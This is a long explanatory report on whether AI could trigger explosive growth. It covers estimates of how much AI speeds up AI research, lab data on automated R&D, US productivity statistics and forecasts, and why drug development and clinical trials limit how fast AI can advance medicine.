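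To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used far more computing power per employee. This shift implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models, instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper, because the largest models grew so fast. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

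The data aren't good enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that each company used one-third as much for research as for training in every year. In the second version, that assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which is one of the quantities that must vary to estimate the elasticity. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent.

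The worry behind the second version remains, because an algorithm that works well in a small model may fail in a large one. More efficient algorithms don't necessarily solve this problem. They let researchers run experiments with less computing power, but they also let companies train more powerful models with the same chips, so researchers must then predict what will work in those models. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and better methods of prediction would make extra AI researchers much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test, which would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much progress each makes. This would be expensive, but would provide better evidence than another statistical analysis of four companies.

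### Help from other kinds of research

If software research can't sustain an explosion by itself, improvements elsewhere might make up the difference. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Better AI software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can run more copies of an AI researcher. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which technological progress raises output and the higher output pays for more research.

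Their condition for explosive growth is that these technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Two fields can meet it together even if neither would on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips increases the progress made each year in that field by 0.8 percent and in the other field by 0.3 percent.

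If software improved alone, its yearly progress would grow more slowly than its level, so its percentage growth rate would fall. But if both fields improve by 1 percent, yearly progress in each rises by 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. With more fields, economists put all these effects into a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of all the loops combined. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

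In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and just 5 percent of other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite, a point called a singularity, within six years. The result weakens the objection about computing power, because in the model the supply of chips can grow along with everything else.

The six-year figure depends on software research being fully automated, which the simulation assumes rather than predicts. The loops outside software are also likely to be slower because they require building factories, data centres and power stations. Still, the simulation shows why an estimate of r for software alone can't rule out explosive growth.

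### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research and development AI already does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

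Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. AI is improving at both, but it has advanced faster in engineering. The second figure, which is smaller but more informative, comes from an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions about research, reported by Cunningham and colleagues. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

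Even when AI writes most of a company's code, research doesn't become several times faster, because people still spend time choosing problems, checking results and waiting for experiments. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers' work about five times as fast would probably be enough. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain should already be producing a clear acceleration.

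Cunningham and colleagues use the same survey to test whether the loop can sustain itself yet. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold rise in productivity over those 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold rise.

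On this evidence the loop was not self-sustaining, especially since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average for the whole period, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't redirect that much scarce computing unless it expected a large benefit.

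Chan and colleagues note that Google reports using AI in almost all of its work on code, technical design and research ideas, though the degree varies by task. This shows how widely Google's staff use AI, but not whether the company's progress has accelerated.

Tests on real work suggest why people are still involved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch studies AI but does not build it, so the test is only indirect evidence about the leading laboratories. More direct evidence comes from OpenAI. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

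AI progress has sped up, but the best-documented acceleration came too early for automated research to explain it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. Nine months later, AI still wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

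A later jump fits the timing of automated research better. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own capability estimates, in which Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher in April 2026 than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months before. Progress became either 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast, depending on which earlier model marks the change in trend. The estimate depends too much on that choice, and on one new model, to show that a lasting acceleration had begun.

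### Fields that need physical experiments

A clear acceleration in AI research might not spread evenly to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI requires only the narrow ones. An AI system could become very good at making training cheaper while improving much more slowly at running a factory or judging whether a treatment is safe.

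The difference comes partly from how AI learns. In programming and mathematics, where AI has recently solved famous open problems, a system can attempt a task many times, check each answer quickly and learn from the successes. AI research shares some of this advantage, because an AI agent can change code, run it and measure the result. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. They also accept that even AI systems better than people at everything might not greatly speed up technology as a whole, because running experiments, setting up supplies of specialised materials and complying with regulation all take time.

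Better AI could reduce some of these delays by choosing more promising experiments, replacing some of them with simulations, or designing robots that run many at once. How much time this saves will vary from field to field, and r for AI software is almost no help in predicting it. A larger AI workforce might plan a five-year clinical trial much better than people do, or find a way to avoid needing it, but it can't observe how patients are doing after five years until five years have passed.

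## What the data show by late 2026, and what forecasters expect

American output per hour of work has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. Both figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover private business outside farming. The recent rate is slightly above the 2.2 percent average since 1947, but below the 2.82 percent that Gordon calculated for the whole economy in 1920–1970.

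In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but a single quarter deserves little weight. The Bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6 percent, and the revision came almost entirely from new data on output. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.4 percent, and about half the rise came in the last three months. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly.

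Labour productivity also rises when businesses use their existing workers and machines more intensively. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per hour of work without any new technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes a TFP series that removes the effect of these changes in intensity. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses this series to compare three periods.

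| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year | Growth of adjusted TFP, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Annual growth in output per hour rose by a full percentage point after 2022, but TFP growth rose by only 0.2 points. Extra capital and more intensive use contributed 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, nearly twice as much as before. TFP growth looks weaker over shorter periods. Frey reported in May that the San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure had grown by just 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports a calculation by INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov that TFP was falling in 2026, though he made it before the strong third quarter. TFP is the usual proxy for technological progress, and growth of 0.7 percent is about what the United States has averaged since 1970,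 so by this measure the slow period has not ended.

The slow period could still be ending, because turning points are hard to see at the time. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance that the economy is in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, and 21 percent based on TFP. When the bank's economists ran the model with data only up to 1997, the results were similarly uncertain, although the computer boom had already begun. That is mildly encouraging, but the results would presumably have been just as uncertain at the start of a rise in growth that didn't last.

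### How much of the pickup is due to AI

AI has probably not raised productivity much so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI has had a small effect and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects developments that predate generative AI. In a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson dates the pickup to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. He points out that Americans also began starting businesses and changing jobs more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better.

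AI's clearest effect is on investment. According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve paper, companies' plans for data centres exceed $1 trillion. But if an American company buys $10 billion of servers from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, and GDP doesn't change. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, ran the build-out through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent with the boom in share prices included. He warns that this is extra demand, which would reverse if the boom ended. His simulation leaves out any gain in productivity.

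Carollo and colleagues find that AI adoption is growing fast among both consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite official surveys from late 2025 in which 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects about 14 percent of the work people do, and that people use it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. If AI makes this work about 40 percent more productive, the total gain in TFP since generative AI arrived is roughly 0.3 percent.

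Furman told 冯 he guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Both numbers are totals over several years, equivalent to 0.1 or 0.2 of a point a year. That is too small to detect in data that the Bureau revises by more than that within weeks.

Economists have also looked for AI's effect on productivity by comparing industries. Li finds that professional services, where AI use is high, contributed more to productivity growth than they did before the pandemic, but information, finance and education did not. Syverson finds that productivity growth sped up more in industries that used more AI, though the link is weak enough to be chance. The link is much stronger without retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot despite little use of AI. He considers this weak evidence, since leaving out an industry that doesn't fit the pattern can strengthen any correlation.

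Stephen Brown of Capital Economics is more confident. He thinks AI is already making a large contribution, because output in information and communication technology has risen while employment there has fallen (quoted in Ma 2026, Fortune). However, those industries also sell the computing that everyone else is rushing to buy, so their output would have jumped even if AI had not made their own staff more productive.

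### The J-curve

A disappointing technology would produce low productivity figures, but a powerful one could too in its early years. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call the second possibility the productivity J-curve. To get much out of AI, a company has to retrain staff, reorganise departments and redesign its processes. Accountants record the cost of this work but not the lasting value it creates.

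Productivity statistics can understate progress while a company reorganizes around AI and overstate it afterward. Suppose a company with 1,000 workers produces $100 million of output a year, and moves 50 of them to redesigning its operations around AI. Output falls to $95 million with the same hours of work, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent, even though the 50 workers are building an asset, much as if they were putting up a new office. When they finish and go back to their old jobs, the improved company produces $110 million. Measured productivity then rises by 16 percent, although the company is only 10 percent more productive than when it began.

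Furman says that some companies have hired people to experiment with AI but have gained little from it so far, most have not adopted it seriously, and perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and become much more productive. If the rest can copy that 10 percent, large productivity gains will follow even without better models.

Syverson says the period of understatement can last well over a decade, so someone could use the J-curve to excuse ten years of disappointing figures. But steady spending on reorganisation lowers the measured level of output without lowering its growth. To understate growth by a full percentage point every year, businesses would have to increase their unrecorded investment by 1 percent of GDP every year. In an economy of over $30 trillion, that means investing roughly $300 billion above the starting level in the first year, $600 billion in the second and $900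 billion in the third. The J-curve could easily account for a few tenths of a point of unmeasured growth, but it is unlikely to account for a boom.

Frey suggests the gains might stay small because AI can be wrong in ways that look right. Someone who knows the subject has to check its work, and this "verification tax" uses up some of the time saved. In a large study of customer support, where answers are easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own projects, AI tools made them 19 percent slower. That trial used the tools of early 2025, and AI can now complete much longer programming tasks, so the 19 percent figure is out of date. The time spent checking remains a problem wherever mistakes do serious harm and are hard to spot.

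### Mathematics without a laboratory

Checking results is much easier in mathematics. A computer can verify every step of a proof once a person or an AI system has written it in a formal language, and nobody has to build equipment or recruit patients. AI has also had its most dramatic effect on research in mathematics. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that an internal version of Astra solved the ten problems before OpenAI had released the model.

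Counts of solved problems can be misleading. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and moved 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier, but nobody had noticed. Such an oversight is much less likely with famous problems, which experts watch closely.

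Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. They also report almost no effect of AI on the economy.

One reason is that GDP counts most research at what it costs, and these results cost little to produce. OpenAI put the computing needed to find Astra's ten solutions at about $2,000, according to thezvi. That figure leaves out the cost of training the model and of the people who wrote up the results. Work that might once have taken a department of mathematicians decades therefore adds very little to GDP.

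Mathematics is also a tiny part of the economy. Even unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, and Americans spend far less on mathematical research than on software. Any larger benefit has to come from applying mathematics in other fields, such as through a faster algorithm or a better design for an aircraft wing. Most famous problems became famous for their depth rather than their usefulness.

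The results still matter for the argument about growth because they show that research can speed up enormously when AI does the thinking and checking its work takes little effort. Nobody could have said that with confidence in 2024. The results don't show that the pace will last, even in mathematics, because the remaining problems may be harder for AI than the ones it has solved.

### One formula, very different forecasts

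Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next few years start from the same calculation. When a task gets cheaper, the economy saves the amount of the reduction multiplied by the task's share of total costs. For AI, that gives

gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI could do about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to use it for about 23 percent of those within ten years. If this cut the total cost of those tasks by an average of about 14.4 percent, total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent, over the decade. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into his formula and found gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Their median of 0.68 points a year is slightly more than Acemoglu's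 total for the decade.

The two studies agreed on the economics but differed on how much AI would be able to do, how widely companies would use it, and how much it would save them. Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on experiments with early chatbots. Official forecasts have nonetheless stayed close to his. According to BMO Economics, the Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add about 0.1 of a point a year to TFP growth, making output 1 percent higher by 2036. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that the office had never included such a gain in its baseline before February 2026. Researchers at Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, then cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. Furman's forecast is close to that lower range. He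 told 冯 that he expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Labour productivity has already grown by 2.5 percent a year since 2023.

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, turned the disagreement into three scenarios. They split the formula into more parts:

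gain in TFP ≈ labour's share of costs × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those actually done with AI × saving on each

In their middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by the start of 2030. (The saving is in logarithms, and 0.45 means that each task costs 36 percent less.)

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
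| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Each of the three inputs is only two and a half to three and a half times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but because they are multiplied together, the gain in TFP is about 20 times as large. People who disagree only moderately about AI can therefore forecast very different economies.

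GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them. In the substantial scenario, the economy has 14 percent more capital than it would without AI, and this accounts for more of the extra output than TFP does. The increase in capital is also one of the less certain parts of the calculation. GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21 to 43 percent higher, depending on how readily investors supply capital.

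The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, and they barely differ before 2028, so today's data fit all three. In a survey of 10,980 American adults for the same paper, typical answers about AI's abilities and use implied something close to the substantial scenario. But respondents were split, with 39 percent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never will.

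### The missing feedback

Faster innovation adds little to growth in these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, AI's help with research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been. Nearly all the growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply.

Under the model's assumptions, AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, and research uses the same mix of goods and labor as the rest of the economy. So when AI makes the economy a third larger, research effort also grows by about a third, and the stock of ideas grows 2.0 percent a year instead of 1.7. By 2030, that difference has had only a couple of years to add up. Even if research effort stayed a third higher forever, the stock of ideas would eventually be only 10 percent larger than it would otherwise be, because ideas get harder to find.

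The result follows quite directly from how the model treats research. Real research involves far more thinking than the average job, so AI should help it more than it helps the economy as a whole. If AI tripled effective research effort instead of raising it by a third, the same equation would give idea growth of about 5 percent a year. Whether AI can triple research effort outside mathematics and software depends on how much experiments limit it.

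The model also leaves out the loop in which better ideas produce better AI. Korinek and colleagues set AI's abilities in advance for each scenario, so any self-improvement is already part of the assumptions. They acknowledge that their estimate for innovation is probably too low, and that their model can't produce the explosive growth found in a paper by Davidson, Korinek and colleagues that models a network of research fields. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft agreed that the estimate was probably too low. Others thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, and some thought the modest one already understated what is visible in the data. The model also has no advanced robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

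So the paper is a good guide to how AI could affect output in the next few years by taking over existing office work. It is little help in judging whether AI will change the long-run growth rate.

### What would mark a real break

The larger a change in growth, the sooner economists could recognise it. If TFP growth typically strays from its trend by about a percentage point in any given year, they would need about 16 years of data to be reasonably sure that the trend had risen by half a point, because averaging reduces the noise only with the square root of the number of years. A rise of one point would take four years to detect, and a rise of two points would take one. If Cowen's forecast of an extra half-point is right, economists may not be able to confirm it until the 2040s. Growth like that of the extreme scenario would be obvious almost at once, and fast enough for MacAskill's side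 to win its bet against Moll.

The slow period would, by definition, be over if adjusted TFP grew by about 1.8 percent a year, its pace before 1970, for most of a decade. Even eight good years would not prove the change permanent, because growth was 2 percent a year during the computer boom from 1996 to 2004 and then faded. A single year of GDP growth above 5 percent would also be striking, since growth in the best year of the dot-com boom was only 4.7 percent.

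The source of the growth also matters. The Federal Reserve (2026) found in a July note that growth was led mostly by AI investment rather than by a real transformation of work and productivity. Stronger evidence of a transformation would be productivity rising fastest in the industries and companies outside the technology sector that use AI most, and continuing to rise after spending on data centres levels off. Manufacturing would be a good place to look, because its productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

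Large-scale automation should lower workers' share of income, which falls by four percentage points in four years in the substantial scenario. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the share reached 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This may not be due to automation, because profits surged in the same quarter and high profits can have many causes.

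Company announcements are weaker evidence. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, expects businesses to be eager to announce it once they are benefiting from AI. But they are already eager to do so, and Mihov thinks some large technology companies attribute layoffs to AI when they are really correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic.

None of these measures would show early on whether AI had raised the long-run growth rate or only increased output once. Better evidence would be a sustained rise in useful discoveries per dollar in fields where researchers have to run experiments, such as materials, energy and medicine. That rise could appear years before the discoveries affected GDP.

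## Why medical research is slow, and how far AI can speed it

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from a first idea to patients. Trials in people take more than half of that time, a median of 8.3 years according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). AI has so far made the most difference in the years before trials begin.

### From a target to an approved drug

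Work on a drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target and changes what it does. They then alter the molecule until it lasts long enough in the body, seems safe and is practical to manufacture. After tests in cells and animals, the company tests the drug in people in three phases, then asks a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it.

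The table takes average times for the first two stages from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, 2011–2020 times for the later stages from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and success rates from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*.

| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Survivors per 100 drugs entering Phase 1 |
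|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choose a target and design a molecule | 4.5 years | – |
| Preclinical | Test it in cells and animals | 1 year | – |
| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 years | 52 |
| Phase 2 | See whether it helps patients | 3.6 years | 15 |
| Phase 3, then review | Confirm the benefit in a large trial and apply for approval | 3.3 + 1.3 years | 8 |

Phase 2 eliminates the largest share of drugs. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Mao and Yan, 2026), more than half of these failures happen because the drug doesn't work, and another 30 percent because it isn't safe enough. Often the molecule does what its designers intended, but the target matters less to the disease than they thought.

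Estimates of the cost of developing an approved drug range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, according to *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotechnology investor in The Century of Biology. The low estimates count only what a company spends on the drug itself, while the high ones add the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. A 2024 report for the US health department estimated that the three phases of clinical trials account for about 68 percent of direct spending, and everything before them for only 7 percent.

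### Eroom's law

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this Eroom's law because it is the reverse of Moore's law. The total fall was about 80-fold, even as research tools became much better. The price of reading a human genome, for example, fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, as McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress*. Yet American regulators approve only about 50 new drugs a year.

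Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes. One, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to compete with every good old drug, many of which are now cheap generics. A new pop song would struggle in the same way if everyone could have the Beatles' whole catalogue for almost nothing. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* summarises the other three. Regulators now accept less risk and demand more evidence. Companies have tended to add people and complexity to their research. They have also replaced slow experiments on whole animals with automated tests of huge numbers of molecules against a single protein.

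Scannell doubts the popular explanation that chemists have already found the easy drugs. He and Jim Bosley argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that it risks being circular, because people judge how easy the remaining drugs are to find by how productive research is. They put more weight on predictive validity, meaning how well a laboratory test or animal model predicts outcomes in patients. In their calculations, raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' outcomes by 0.1 can be worth at least as much as screening ten times as many molecules.

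AI would address the cause Scannell and Bosley consider most important if it could predict what works in people. If it only produces more candidates to test in the same poor disease models, it will be another cheap tool that fails to raise the number of useful drugs. Neither kind of AI does much about competition from old drugs or the caution of regulators.

It isn't clear whether the decline has stopped. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity in new drugs more than doubled between 2007 and 2014, but approvals were unusually low in 2007 and high in 2014. *The endless frontier?* (2020) finds that failure rates fell after 2010 in every stage except Phase 3, although in human trials they stayed above 1990s levels. But *The Century of Biology* reports that Scannell's recent update shows the decline continuing, and trials have become more expensive. A co-founder of the drug company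 Regeneron recalls paying $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988, compared with as much as $500,000 now. The decline may have slowed, but there is no sign of a recovery that would reverse much of it.

### Two large advances

Development is occasionally much faster than these averages. The Covid-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer spent eight months in clinical development. The median for infectious disease medicines approved in Europe over a recent decade was 7.3 years, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*.

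That vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. The injected mRNA makes the patient's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise the virus from it. Scientists can adapt such a vaccine to a new virus mostly by changing the mRNA's sequence, so they were able to design candidates within days of seeing the coronavirus's genome. They could do this only because others had spent decades learning how to get mRNA into cells safely and which part of a coronavirus to copy.

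The trials were quick for other reasons. Governments ordered doses in advance, so companies could overlap the phases and start manufacturing before they knew the results. The disease was also spreading fast. The main trial enrolled more than 43,000 people, but its result rested on 170 infections, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. These took a few months to accumulate during a pandemic, but the same trial for a rare infection could have taken many years, however good the vaccine was.

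GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar, were a large advance that came slowly. The first reached diabetes patients in 2005, and American regulators approved semaglutide, sold as Wegovy, for obesity only in 2021. In its main obesity trial, people taking it lost about 15 percent of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent on a placebo. To show that it also prevented heart attacks and strokes, researchers ran a separate trial that followed 17,604 people for more than three years on average.

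The delay was partly a failure of imagination. Small biotechnology companies depend on large ones to buy them, and the large ones showed little interest in obesity. According to The Century of Biology, founders and investors overlooked the biggest product opportunity in the industry's history. Two large companies, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, developed the breakthrough products themselves.

### A century of progress in a decade

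The best-known optimistic forecast relies heavily on missed opportunities. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He defines this as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

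Amodei imagines such systems doing everything a biologist does. Besides analysing data that people have collected, they would design experiments, direct robots or human assistants, and invent new ways of measuring things.

He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool that lets scientists measure or change living things precisely. Examples are CRISPR, which edits genes, and mRNA vaccines. He thinks enough good researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate, for several reasons. The same few people often make more than one, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many also began as small, poorly funded projects.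 Most don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold acceleration, because some experiments have to be done in sequence, and cells and animals take time to grow. But he thinks trials could take about a year. He thinks much of the delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so a company needs a very large trial to show that it is worth taking.

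His evidence for a tenfold speed-up is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed chance because we now know it worked. In the 1980s it was one of many curiosities in bacteria, and most of the others led nowhere. A smarter scientist would pick better ideas to test, but someone would still have to test them. The supply of overlooked ideas may also run down. AI systems that had read all of biology might find a large backlog of them within a few years, and then have to wait for new experiments.

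Some of his forecasts also go beyond what a century of ordinary progress would achieve. For example, he thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, which would take almost 150 years at the 2 percent annual decline he cites.

Long trials delay treatments more than they slow discovery. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen sites, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment 11 years later, in late 2023. If AI made ten such discoveries in five years but treatments still took 11 years to develop, the compressed century of discovery would happen on schedule, and patients would benefit about a decade later. The benefits would be delayed but not reduced, unless later discoveries depended on the results of earlier trials.

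### What holds up a trial

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for more and cheaper trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that later discoveries depend on earlier trials. She was replying to an interview in which Amodei again suggested that trials could take a year. She thinks he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Even a company that is certain its drug works must recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for results.

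Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, rats with their ovaries removed. Partly for this reason, 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8 percent for drugs in general. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development. Trials have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable, so a typical Phase 3 trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

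Investors avoid diseases whose trials take a long time to give results. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA based about 92 percent of blood cancer approvals on surrogate endpoints, which are early signs used in place of longer survival, such as the disappearance of cancer cells. It did so for only about half of solid tumour approvals. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research spending. If AI produced better drugs but trials stayed slow, the gains would go mostly to diseases with quick results, and treatments for ageing would probably come last.

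AI also needs data from people. Most AI systems for drug development are trained mainly on data from animals and cells in dishes, which are often poor guides to human disease. Better human data would have to come from trials, especially small early ones in which scientists learn how a drug behaves in the body. Teslo therefore describes a loop in which better AI needs better trial data, and the speed of the trials limits the speed of the loop.

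There is plenty of evidence that biology lacks the data AI needs. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, points out that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could learn to predict the shapes of proteins because biologists had spent about 50 years building a large, tidy collection of known structures. No similar collection exists for cancer, and scientists usually have to kill a cell to measure what is in it, so they can't watch the same cell change. McCarty notes that biologists still don't know what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40 percent died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal.

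More intelligence could still help. A reader of Teslo's essay at Asimov Press objected that an AI as capable as the best scientists would need no more data than they do, and might invent faster ways of getting it, such as accurate simulations or organs grown in a laboratory. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI can't contribute anything until large trials have been run. It gives less reason to think such substitutes would soon be good enough to trust, since scientists would have to check them against results in people.

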